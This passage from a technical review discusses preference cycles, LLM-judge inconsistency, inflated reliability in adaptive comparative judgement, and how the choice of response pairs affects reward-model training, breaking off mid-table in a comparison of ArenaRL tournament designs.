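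Conflicting criteria can produce cycles even without raters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measurements of language models, such as accuracy, speed and output length, as voters. It tried every combination of three measurements from a list of six. For 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a knowledge test, at least one combination produced a majority cycle among the models. This shows how easily cycles can arise when criteria conflict, but not how often they would arise among raters.

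A Bradley–Terry reward model can't represent any of these cycles, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out. For the three equal groups, its best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Some newer models avoid this by scoring pairs of responses instead of single ones.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model and treats it as a smooth approximation to partly cyclic preferences. One of its data-filtering steps keeps an original label only if it agrees with a trusted reward model and with either a second reward model or LLM judges. This removes careless answers, but it can also remove the considered preferences of a minority.

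### Votes on AI models

There is some evidence of cycles in people's votes on AI output. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined seven sets of votes and found cycles in four of them, covering image generators, video generators, models that interpret images, and older chatbots. The other three sets, which covered five newer text models, search tools, and image generators again, had none. In all seven sets, one model beat every other model, so an error-free bracket would have found it.

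The cycles may be noise. Among the image generators, people preferred model B to D 52% of the time, D to C 52% of the time and C to B 51% of the time. It takes about 10,000 votes for a 51% result to be two standard errors above 50%. For the older chatbots and the video generators, the paper's minimum was one vote per pair of models, so a single person's choice could have completed a cycle.

Even if the image cycle is real, ordinary noise in the votes is a bigger problem for a bracket. The best image generator, model A, won between 60% and 74% of its votes against each rival, but it would win an eight-model bracket with one vote per comparison less than 30% of the time. The cycle among B, C and D would do little harm by comparison, since people find those three almost equally good.

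These votes also provide little evidence about cycles among responses to a single prompt, because each percentage combines many prompts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that researchers have no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

### Cycles in LLM judges' answers

An LLM judge can choose like a group of people with different tastes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a language model's choices may come from several orderings that are each consistent on their own but look incoherent when combined.

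*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured how often this kind of inconsistency occurs in evaluation. Two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared responses from three models at a time to about 800 instructions. Each judge evaluated every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave, counting an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The table shows the percentage of instructions with non-transitive results, with and without the tie rule.

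| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | Without tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Without tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, then small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small, then large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Both small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

Most of the violations are therefore not cycles. The tie rule also counts as violations cases in which A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. A judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly could produce such cases. For example, if it preferred A to B and B to C with probability 0.52 each, it would prefer A to C with probability 0.54.

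GPT-3.5-Turbo had so many near-ties because it often favoured a response for its position. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons, and two opposite answers average to about one half. Without the tie rule, it looks about as consistent as GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, then determined its answers. A judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle, so a low rate of cycles is poor evidence of good judgment.

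Better judges can produce more cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned in writing before comparing the three most similar models, the order of the responses affected it less, but without the tie rule, the number of instructions with intransitive results rose from 23 to 47. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* likewise found that written reasoning made judges more accurate and more intransitive.

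#### From single prompts to whole models

Averaging over all the instructions removed the cycles. The win rates from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of 20 models contained no strict cycle in any of the 1,140 sets of three. One cycle appeared when each comparison used a single call with the answers in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Smaller inconsistencies remained in the original win rates. GPT-4-Turbo, also a contestant, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo also won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

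Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, explain how results can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. Suppose scores alone would give A a lead of 1 over B, B a lead of 1 over C and A a lead of 2 over C. A cyclic part of size 1 adds 1 to each of the first two leads and subtracts 1 from the third, making them 2, 2 and 1. The order is still A, B, C, and a cycle appears only if the cyclic part is larger than 2.

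This is enough to change a ranking based on one fixed opponent. When the researchers ranked the models 20 times, using a different model as the opponent each time, only 20% of models kept the same place every time. They then compared full pairwise comparison with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4-Turbo as the only opponent. The table shows how closely each ranking matched Chatbot Arena's human votes, with the number of misordered pairs calculated from Kendall's τ.

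| Ranking | Spearman correlation | Kendall's τ | Misordered pairs of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One opponent | 0.814 | 0.632 | 35 |
| Full comparison | 0.854 | 0.684 | 30 |
| One opponent, corrected for length | 0.950 | 0.821 | 17 |
| Full comparison, corrected for length | 0.964 | 0.863 | 13 |

Full comparison put four or five more pairs in the right order, while correcting for the judge's preference for long responses fixed 17 or 18. Full comparison used ten times as many comparisons, so some of its gain may come from more data rather than from resolving inconsistencies.

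#### Adding models with SWIM

To reduce the cost, the researchers proposed Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM, which adds models to a ranking one at a time:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen ranked model on every instruction.
2. Fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the results so far.
3. Compare the new model with the ranked model closest to it in score, leaving out those it has already met, and fit the scores again.
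4. Repeat the third step until the new model has met about $\log_2 M$ opponents, where $M$ is the number of models already ranked.

A model joining a ranking of 16 meets four opponents instead of 16. Building a ranking of 20 from scratch takes 65 of the 190 possible pairings. In tests on random samples of the 20 models, SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as closely as full comparison did, and both agreed with it more closely than AlpacaEval did. The researchers didn't test SWIM with the correction for length.

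SWIM suits a leaderboard that gains a model every few weeks, because the existing models don't have to play each other again. It makes a ranking less dependent on any one opponent, but it still assumes that a single score can describe each model. After the first comparison, it pairs the new model with opponents that have similar scores, so it will often miss a distant opponent whose unexpected win would reveal a cycle.

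## Whether results can be trusted when earlier answers choose the pairs

A Swiss tournament uses most of its answers both to score the items and to choose the next pairs. A lucky win therefore raises an item's score and changes which opponents it meets. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from educational assessment, where researchers have argued about a method called adaptive comparative judgment for more than a decade.

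In adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ), teachers or examiners see two pieces of student work and choose the better one, and software uses their earlier choices to pick the next pair. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which 28 judges, most of them teachers, compared 357 design and technology portfolios. After four Swiss rounds, the software estimated a score for every portfolio and chose pairs whose scores were about 0.67 apart on the Bradley–Terry scale. At that gap, the better portfolio should win about two times in three, and the comparison gives about 90% as much information as one between equally good portfolios.

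The judges made 3,416 comparisons, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs. Alastair Pollitt, who developed the pairing method, calculated a reliability of 0.95, which is very high for a school examination. He later claimed that adaptive pairing was more reliable than ordinary marking and needed far fewer judgments than random pairing. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, describe the claim as a reliability of at least 0.94 after about 13 comparisons per item. An earlier meta-analysis had found that random pairing takes 26 to 37 comparisons per item to reach even 0.90.

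Pollitt's measure was scale separation reliability, or SSR, the share of the variation in the estimated scores that isn't measurement error:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}.$$

Here $SD$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. In the Goldsmiths trial, the standard deviation was 4.45 times the typical standard error, so the SSR was $1 - 1/4.45^2$, or 0.95. Anything that spreads the scores apart raises the SSR, whether or not it reflects real differences in quality.

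### High reliability from random answers

If judges chose at random, a sound measure of reliability would be close to zero. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 from random data.

Suppose that 100 essays are equally good and one of them, by chance, wins 12 of its 20 comparisons. If its opponents were average, its Bradley–Terry score would be $\ln(12/8)$, or 0.41. But adaptive pairing matches it with essays that have also been lucky. If those essays have an average score of 0.41, its score rises to 0.81. This in turn raises their scores, because they were compared with an essay that now looks stronger. The scores of unlucky essays lower one another in the same way.

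The standard errors stay small because the model treats these close comparisons as highly informative. With 20 evenly matched comparisons per essay, the standard error is about 0.45, so the estimated scores need a standard deviation of only 1.0 to give a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.8.

Verhavert and colleagues add that adaptive pairing makes contradictory answers less likely. Three Swiss rounds among eight responses can't produce a three-way cycle, even if the rater decides every answer by coin toss, whereas three rounds of random pairing can. So if a short Swiss tournament has no cycles, that is poor evidence that the rater was consistent.

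A similar problem appeared in a test with real judges. Kimbell describes how Digital Assess, the company behind the software, had two groups rank the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The SSR was 0.95, but the two groups' scores correlated at only 0.64. If the true reliability had been 0.95, the correlation should have been about 0.95 too. The gap was much smaller in two studies of mathematics work, where the SSR was about 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, so the problem doesn't affect every subject equally.

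### The same essays with adaptive and random pairs

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations were unrealistic. In response, Vitello and Bramley (2017) ran an experiment with real examiners and 150 English essays by 16-year-olds, reported in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. Eighteen examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, at 14.4 comparisons per essay, and 16 others judged random pairs, at 13.3 per essay. The first group also judged nearly every possible pair from 20 of the essays, which gave the researchers a scale whose spread adaptive pairing hadn't inflated.

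The adaptive study had an SSR of 0.97. The round-robin reduced that figure to 0.82, and the random study had an SSR of 0.70.

The adaptive scores had a standard deviation of 4.65, compared with 1.52 when Hamilton and Tawn combined the data from all three parts. An essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay 99% of the time on the adaptive scale and 82% of the time on the combined scale. The combined data also had a lower SSR than the adaptive data alone, although they contained more than twice as many judgments per essay. More data should make scores more reliable, so this was another sign that the 0.97 was wrong.

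The corrected figure of 0.82 is still well above 0.70. Since error variance is inversely proportional to the number of judgments, random pairing would have needed about 26 comparisons per essay to reach 0.82. This suggests that adaptive pairing saved about 45% of the judging. But the two studies used different examiners, and those in the adaptive study may simply have been more consistent. The random study's scores also correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. So the two studies don't establish whether adaptive pairing made the scores more accurate.

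### Correcting the scores

An item that wins all its comparisons has no finite Bradley–Terry score, so analysts usually add a small correction that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Hamilton and Tawn tested four such corrections in the simulations described earlier, using three distributions of true scores, each with a standard deviation of 2. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of distribution and pairing method. Under Swiss pairing, three of the corrections still left strong items with scores that were too high and weak items with scores that were too low.

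The most common correction in educational research, the ε-adjustment, moves each item's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons. This does little under Swiss pairing, because strong items face strong opponents and don't win much more than half the time. The α-adjustment, which did work, adds a tiny imaginary win for each item against every other item. Its effect depends on the model's predicted win rate for an item against all the others, not on the item's actual record.

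Suppose a strong essay wins 12 of 20 comparisons against strong opponents, and the model predicts that it would win 95% of the time against the field. With both corrections set to 0.3, the ε-adjustment subtracts $0.3 \times (2 \times 0.60 - 1)$, or 0.06 of a win, while the α-adjustment subtracts $0.3 \times (2 \times 0.95 - 1)$, or 0.27.

Hamilton and Tawn also applied the corrections to the examiners' judgments of the 150 essays. The table shows the standard deviation of the resulting scores. Firth's method is a general statistical correction, and the dummy item is an imaginary average essay that every real essay beats and loses to equally often.

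| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite fit | 1.52 |
| Firth's method | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment, 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item, 0.25 | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The α-adjustment had to be stronger than in the simulations to make the adaptive scores agree with the combined data, but at that strength it compressed the random scores too much. The right setting therefore depends on how closely the software matches the pairs, and an organiser can't easily know that setting in advance.

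#### The bootstrap remedy

Hamilton and Tawn's preferred solution is to measure the stretching by simulation and subtract it:

1. Fit scores to the real results.
2. Treat those scores as the truth and simulate the whole tournament again, keeping only the real first-round pairs. The simulated results choose all the later pairs.
3. Fit scores to the simulated results, and repeat the simulation 40 times.
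4. Work out how far each item's average simulated score differs from the score in step 1, and subtract the difference from that score.

If an essay's original score is 3.0 and its simulated scores average 3.8, the tournament seems to add about 0.8, so the corrected score is 2.2. In 100 further simulations of each condition, subtracting this difference reduced the bias to nearly zero, whichever of the four corrections the researchers started with. The spread of the simulated scores also gives a margin of error for each item.

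The organiser has to know the exact pairing rule to use the bootstrap. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't use it on the 150 essays because the adaptive software's specifications weren't available. They tentatively recommend the α-adjustment at 0.5 in such cases. The bootstrap also assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it can't correct for a shared preference for long essays or for cycles in the judges' preferences.

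An organiser can't skip the correction just because the results look normal. Hamilton and Tawn show that a given set of results produces the same fitted scores whether the pairs were chosen randomly or adaptively. Adaptive pairing causes bias by making results that lead to extreme scores more likely.

### What adaptive pairing still gains

Hamilton and Tawn want organisers to keep using adaptive pairing. They argue that it collects more information per judgment, and that problems with measuring reliability are holding back a more efficient method.

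Verhavert and colleagues similarly note that close pairing may genuinely reduce the standard errors. They also point out that stretching matters less if the organiser wants only a ranking, since multiplying every score by three leaves the order unchanged. It matters when someone uses the distances between scores, for example to set a pass mark or predict how often one response will beat another. But the bias isn't exactly the same for every item, so it can change the order too.

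In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) measure true reliability in simulations as the squared correlation between true and estimated scores. Stretching all the scores equally doesn't change this correlation, and they conclude that SSR can be useful even when the spread is too large. But they studied random pairs in conditions where they expected SSR to be too low, so their result doesn't show that SSR is safe to use with adaptive data.

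The gain from adaptive pairing also depends on how much the items differ. Kimbell describes simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch (2018) in which adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing, but only when judges could easily tell the items apart. Their example of such items had a standard deviation of 6.6. Bramley considers 1.9 realistic, and the 150 essays had a standard deviation of about 1.5.

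### Changes to the platforms

Rangel-Smith and Lynch investigated the problem for Digital Assess and recommended pairing items at least 1.5 to 2.5 apart in estimated score, instead of 0.67. They also advised ignoring the SSR until at least 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5, or 12 for a gap of 2.5. Kimbell reports that Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would remove the inflation. RM Education later acquired the software and adopted the recommendations in its product, RM Compare. No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgment, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

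The wider gap removes much of the benefit of adaptive pairing. If the estimated scores are right, a pair 1.5 apart provides about 60% as much information as an even pair, and a pair 2.5 apart only 28%. When scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.9, random pairs average about 50%. The repaired method therefore has a small advantage over random pairing at the narrower gap and none at the wider one. Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptivity is worth it when random pairs give a secure result with a few more rounds.

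RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* acknowledges that the inflation was real and recommends an SSR of at least 0.8 for important decisions. It also suggests starting with about ten comparisons per item, watching the SSR as judging proceeds, and adding rounds only if it is too low. This is risky because Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that SSR was biased in the first ten rounds under every setting they tried, so an organiser who stops as soon as it reaches 0.8 may be stopping because of the inflation.

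A stopping rule based on standard errors does not depend on the spread of scores, which adaptive pairing can exaggerate. Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025) simulated rules that stop when the standard error reaches 0.40, 0.35 or 0.30, using sets of 250 to 1,000 items, in *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*. Even if every pair is evenly matched, reaching 0.40 takes at least 25 comparisons per item, and reaching 0.30 takes at least 44.

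#### Newer tests

The most demanding recent test is *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026), in which nine examiners used RM Compare to compare 107 law examination papers, some of them 4,000 words long. Each paper appeared in about 15 comparisons. The SSR was 0.85 for one course and 0.89 for the other. More than 90% of papers received a grade within one step of their grade in ordinary marking, but fewer than half received the same grade. When experts reviewed papers with conflicting grades, they found signs that the examiners making the comparisons had often favoured structure and readability over deeper legal reasoning.

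The study had no group judging random pairs, so it can't show how much of the SSR was inflation. The ordinary grades are also an imperfect standard, since each usually came from one examiner. RM Compare's reply, *What the latest ACJ research means for real‑world assessment* (2026), still presents adaptive pairing as a way to reduce the number of judgments.

The company also cites a 2025 study of spoken English by Wang and Zheng to support its figures. According to RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, SSR values of at least 0.90 in that study went with strong agreement between two halves of the judges. Such agreement is better evidence than SSR alone, but judges in the same adaptive session aren't fully independent, because each half's answers help choose the pairs the other half sees.

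### How many judgments each item needs

The usual measure of agreement is split-halves reliability, in which an analyst randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits scores to each group's answers, and correlates the two sets of scores. The final figure is the median or mean correlation over many random splits.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, calculated SSR and split-halves reliability for 101 sets of human judgments. The medians were 0.91 for SSR and 0.79 for split-halves reliability. The split-halves figure is lower partly because each half has only half the data. A standard correction for this, $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, raises 0.79 to 0.88.

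Among datasets in the sample with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, the 19 that used adaptive pairing had an average SSR of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the 32 that didn't. These were different studies of different things, so the gap isn't a direct measure of inflation, but Kinnear and colleagues excluded the adaptive datasets when they worked out their advice.

Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Since each comparison involves two items, every item appears in about 20. RM Compare advises starting with about ten comparisons per item, apparently missing this factor of two. It also applies a result from non-adaptive data to adaptive sessions. Kinnear and colleagues also recommend an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. When the SSR calculated from half the judges was above 0.8, that half's scores had a correlation above 0.7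 with the other half's in 32 of 35 datasets.

This advice means 80 judgments for eight responses, almost three full round-robins, and 320 for 32 responses, about two-thirds of a round-robin. Three Swiss rounds among eight responses give each response three comparisons, so the standard error of each score is at least about 1.15. A developer can still learn something by averaging over many prompts, but the scores for any single prompt will be very uncertain.

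Even large numbers of judgments don't guarantee reliable scores. Three datasets had an SSR below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. In all three, members of the public tasted coffee, ice cream or pizza, and they probably liked different things. Raters choosing between responses may also have different preferences. Crompvoets and colleagues recommend 41 comparisons per item for a trustworthy SSR.

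### Checking adaptive preference data

A developer who uses Swiss pairing can reserve some judgments for random pairs. The developer should draw these pairs before the first round and keep their results out of both the pairing and the fitted scores. Suppose the scores predict that the favourite will win 90% of 200 random pairs, but raters choose it only 75% of the time. The standard error is about three percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The developer can then multiply all the scores by whatever number below 1 best fits the random pairs, which narrows the exaggerated gaps between scores without changing their order. With only eight responses per prompt, the developer would have to combine random pairs from many prompts.

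That check shows whether the scores are too far apart, but not whether Swiss pairing was worth using. To test that, the developer needs to compare the Swiss results with results from an equal number of judgments on random pairs. The mathematics search benchmark described earlier included such a control, which showed no clear advantage for Swiss pairing.

A second group of raters can also repeat the tournament from a new random first round. The correlation between the two groups' scores shows how consistent the results are across different raters and pairs. The second group shouldn't continue the first group's tournament, because its pairs would depend on the first group's errors. If the judge is an LLM, a different model could judge the second tournament, since the same one may repeat its mistakes.

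Developers who keep adding models to a leaderboard can also avoid the problem by comparing each new model only with a reference set whose scores are already fixed. Verhavert and colleagues developed this approach for student work, using reference sets of 140 and 200 pieces that judges had already compared in semi-random pairs. The software chooses the reference piece closest to the new item's current score, but a lucky win can't change that piece's score, so new items can't affect one another's scores. Computer-adaptive tests avoid the problem in the same way, because test-makers fix each question's difficulty beforehand. In a real assessment and a simulation, the method needed fewer comparisons than semi-random pairing and was equally accurate, without stretching the scale. It is less useful for ranking responses to a single new prompt, because the developer would first have to build a reference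 set for that prompt.

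## What helps when the data train a model

A tournament ranks the responses to one prompt, but a reward model has to score responses to prompts that no rater has seen. Each extra comparison on one prompt uses a judgment that the developer could have collected on a different prompt.

### More prompts or more comparisons per prompt

Suppose a developer can afford 2,800 comparisons.

| Plan | Comparisons per prompt | Prompts | Responses to generate |
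|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison of eight | 28 | 100 | 800 |
| Three Swiss rounds with eight | 12 | 233 | 1,864 |
| Knockout of eight | 7 | 400 | 3,200 |
| One pair | 1 | 2,800 | 5,600 |

Raters have about 5,600 responses on screen under every plan, but only with one pair per prompt are all of them different.

To see why this matters, suppose the reward model should learn how often people prefer the shorter of two responses. On half of all prompts, such as quick factual questions, they prefer it 80% of the time. On the other half they prefer it 40% of the time, so the average is 60%. With one comparison on each of 2,800 random prompts, the standard error of the estimated average is

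$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{2800}} \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points}.$$

With 28 comparisons on each of 100 prompts, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{2800} + \frac{0.04}{100}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The term with 2,800 comes from disagreement among raters on the same prompt, and the term with 100 comes from chance in which prompts the developer chose. More judgments on the same 100 prompts can't reduce the second term, so the 2,800 comparisons are only about as precise as 510 on separate prompts. If people had the same taste on every prompt, the two plans would be equally precise.

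Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested the trade-off between more prompts and more responses per prompt on mathematics questions. They trained some reward models on all 11,000 questions, with 5 to 40 solutions to each, and others on fewer questions with 40 solutions to each. For example, five solutions to every question give the same amount of data as 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. With equal amounts of data, the reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at picking a right answer from 4 or 64 new attempts. However, the labels recorded whether each solution was correct, not which of two solutions was better, and every training set had at least five solutions per question. The results therefore support using many prompts but don't show that one pair per prompt is best.

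The balance may differ for data that test a reward model. In simulations with artificial raters, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) held the number of comparisons fixed and varied the number of responses per prompt. With more responses, a reward model's accuracy on the test better predicted how well it would pick the best of many responses, though the benefit soon faded when there were few comparisons. More responses made no significant difference to predictions about reinforcement learning, in which the reward model's scores guide the training of a language model.

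### Strong responses and close pairs

A developer who buys one comparison per prompt still has to choose the pair, and a tournament selects some pairs more often than others. In a random bracket of eight with an error-free rater, the best response appears in three of the seven comparisons and the worst in only one. On average, the two responses in a comparison are 3 places apart in the true order in the first round, 2.4 in the semi-finals and 1.6 in the final. Four of the seven comparisons are in the first round, so the shift towards strong, similar responses is mild. Repeating the final to protect against errors increases the shift. Swiss pairing keeps weak responses in the tournament but also matches them with similar ones.

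The earlier argument for close pairs was that a comparison gives information $p(1-p)$ about the difference between two scores. A reward model, however, has to learn what makes scores differ. Suppose each response has some measurable quality $x$, and its score is $wx$, where training has to find the weight $w$. If two responses differ in quality by $\Delta x$, their score difference is $d = w\,\Delta x$, and the comparison gives information about the weight equal to

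$$(\Delta x)^2\, p(1-p) = \frac{d^2\, p(1-p)}{w^2}.$$

A comparison gives the most information about $w$ when $d$ is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A pair in which the better response wins 62% of the time gives about 13% as much. Comparing two responses of identical quality gives no information about $w$, even though the result is the hardest to predict.

Real reward models have to learn many qualities at once, and a close pair can be useful if it makes the rater choose between those qualities. A rater who chooses between a short answer with a small mistake and a long correct one shows how they weigh accuracy against brevity. But when two responses are alike, the labels may be noisy and expensive, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

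The best evidence on which pairs to choose comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026). They collected responses from 30 language models to each of about 60,000 prompts, then used different rules to choose one pair per prompt. An LLM judge scored responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response in each pair with the higher average was labelled as preferred. Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of pairs, and separately trained a language model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a reward-model benchmark and on the average of four language-model benchmarks, all scored from 0 to 1.

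| Pair chosen for each prompt | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Two likely winners (Double Thompson Sampling) | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Likely winner and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| Pair with the most uncertain result (InfoMax) | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Best of four and a random one of the other three | +0.287 | +0.036 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
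| Likely strong and likely weak response (DRTS) | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Pair with the largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Responses from a large and a small Qwen model | +0.100 | +0.137 |

The researchers count differences of at least 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for language models as significant. By that standard, both rules for finding the winner produced worse reward models than random pairs did. The rules did find strong responses, but pairing two strong responses gave the reward model little contrast to learn from.

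Pairing the best of four responses with a random loser also did no better than random pairs. Pairing it with a clearly weak response helped. A wide gap in quality isn't enough, though, because always pairing responses from the same large and small Qwen models gave by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety.

None of these rules is a knockout or a Swiss tournament, so we can only infer whether tournament data would do harm. Any harm is probably smaller than that from Double Thompson Sampling, since a bracket's random first round still includes many uneven pairs. The pool of 30 models also had much wider gaps in quality than eight responses from one model would. The results for language models also depend on the training method. Random pairs and Double Thompson Sampling did much better with two alternatives to DPO, but only on large datasets.

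A developer who needs a bracket to find the best response can still improve the training data by adding some random pairs or comparing the winner with first-round losers. Keeping all of a prompt's comparisons in one training batch can avoid the overfitting that InstructGPT's developers encountered.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

When all the responses to a prompt are similar, no pair of them gives much contrast. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) propose comparing responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula allows this because it uses only the difference between two scores, and a reward model scores each response together with its prompt.

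Their theorem concerns how accurately raters label pairs. Two random responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in score than two responses to the same prompt, because average scores also vary between prompts. If raters make fewer mistakes on wider gaps, they will label the cross-prompt pairs more accurately. The theorem assumes that the scores on each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, and that further widening helps raters less when the gap is already wide.

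For example, suppose the score difference between two random responses to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula then picks the better response 67.5% of the time. If average scores vary between prompts as much as scores vary within a prompt, the score difference between responses to different prompts has twice the variance, and the rater picks the better response 72.5% of the time.

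Sun and colleagues compared reward models trained on pairs of responses to different prompts with reward models trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. They used six language models, two sets of prompts and 40,000 comparisons per reward model. An existing reward model, with noise added, supplied the preference labels. When each new reward model was used to choose the best of 500 responses to a prompt, the ones trained on pairs from different prompts made better choices.

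To find out why, they generated ten responses to each prompt and used only the two with the middle scores. Comparisons within prompts then often failed to produce a useful reward model, while comparisons across prompts still worked. When they used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses instead, comparisons across prompts lost most of their advantage. Random pairs from the same prompt had score gaps about as small as the middle pairs, so low contrast may be common in practice.

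Comparisons across prompts also help determine the overall level of scores on one prompt relative to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that comparisons within prompts can't do this, because preferences depend only on score differences. A developer doesn't need the relative level to choose among responses to the same prompt, but does need it to discard every response below a fixed score.

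The results with the artificial rater may not carry over to people. A program that already has a score for every response can easily compare a poem with an answer to a medical question, but people may have no settled view about which is better. Some of their choices might also reflect which prompt was easier or more interesting. Sun and colleagues' experiments are a good reason to try the method with people, but human comparisons might not bring the gain in accuracy that the theorem predicts.

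### Responses that share a beginning

The structure of the data can also matter even when the number of comparisons and the rule for choosing pairs stay the same. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared responses generated separately with responses generated as a tree. To build the tree, the model writes a beginning, continues it in two ways, then continues each of those in two ways, and so on. Each path through the tree is a complete response, and neighbouring paths share much of their text.

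One theory represents the responses as points in a network, linked either by comparisons or by similarities the model has already learned. The estimated score difference between two responses nobody has compared depends on a path of links between them, and each link adds uncertainty. A good dataset therefore gives most pairs a short, reliable path. According to the theory, trees work better when responses are very diverse and comparisons are scarce, but under other conditions separate responses work better or neither has an advantage. The theory considers only one prompt at a time, so it doesn't show how many prompts to use.

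Qiu and colleagues built datasets of about 20,000 pairs of each type for conversation, dialogue summaries and school mathematics, using GPT-4 to provide the preferences. They trained reward models on these datasets, used the reward models to train language models, and had GPT-4 compare the results. The models trained with tree data won 74% of comparisons in conversation, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summaries, averaging 65%. Skipping the shared beginnings also cut the text to read by about a fifth on average, but saved nothing for summaries.

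This is consistent with the finding that wide gaps help, because two responses can share most of their text and still differ greatly in quality. A shared beginning may make the cause of the difference easier to learn. However, GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged most of the results, so learning a preference peculiar to GPT-4 would have counted as success. Both datasets also used random pairs, so the experiment gives no reason to choose a knockout, Swiss pairing or full comparison.

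### Five designs in ArenaRL

Tournaments have a more direct use in reinforcement learning, where some methods generate a group of responses to each prompt anyway and reinforce the better ones. *ArenaRL*, published in January 2026, uses the ranking within each group as the reward, without training a reward model first. In a group of eight, the top response gets 1, the bottom one gets 0 and the others are evenly spaced between them. After standardisation, the rewards run from about +1.5 to −1.5. An error in the order therefore affects training even if the winner is right.

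The developers chose rankings because scoring each response separately became less useful as the model improved. An LLM judge might score all the responses between 0.8 and 0.9, with random variation as large as the real differences between them.

The experiment started with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and fine-tuned it on examples of travel planning. Training then continued with each of five designs on groups of eight attempts. Qwen3-Max judged every pair in both orders, based on the reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer. The test had 250 tasks, 50 from each of five types. Two LLM judges compared the trained model's work with a reference answer from a stronger model. The last two columns split the average win rate into "Search", which asks for places near a location, and the other four types.

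| Design | Comparisons per group | Average win rate | Search | Other four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Comparison with one anchor | 7 | 27.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 28.3% | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
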